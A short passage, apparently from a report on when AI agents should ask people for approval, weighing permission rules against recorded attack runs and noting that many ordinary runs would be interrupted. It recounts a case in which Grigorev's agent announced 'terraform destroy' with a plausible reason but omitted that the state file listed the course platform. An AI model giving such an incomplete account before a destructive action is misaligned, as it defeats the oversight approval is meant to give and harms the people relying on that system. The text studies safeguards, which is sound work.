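The last rule caught the most attacks with hardly any more requests than asking about every change. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web pages the agent had read as a possible source of leaks. But about 85% of the successful ordinary runs would have been interrupted at least once. The test used recorded runs, so it couldn't measure how people would have responded.

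A person who gets many approval requests may approve a dangerous one, and even a single request may not prevent a mistake if it leaves out an important fact. Grigorev's agent announced "terraform destroy" before running it and gave a reason that sounded sensible. It didn't mention that the state file now listed the course platform, so Grigorev had no reason to stop it.
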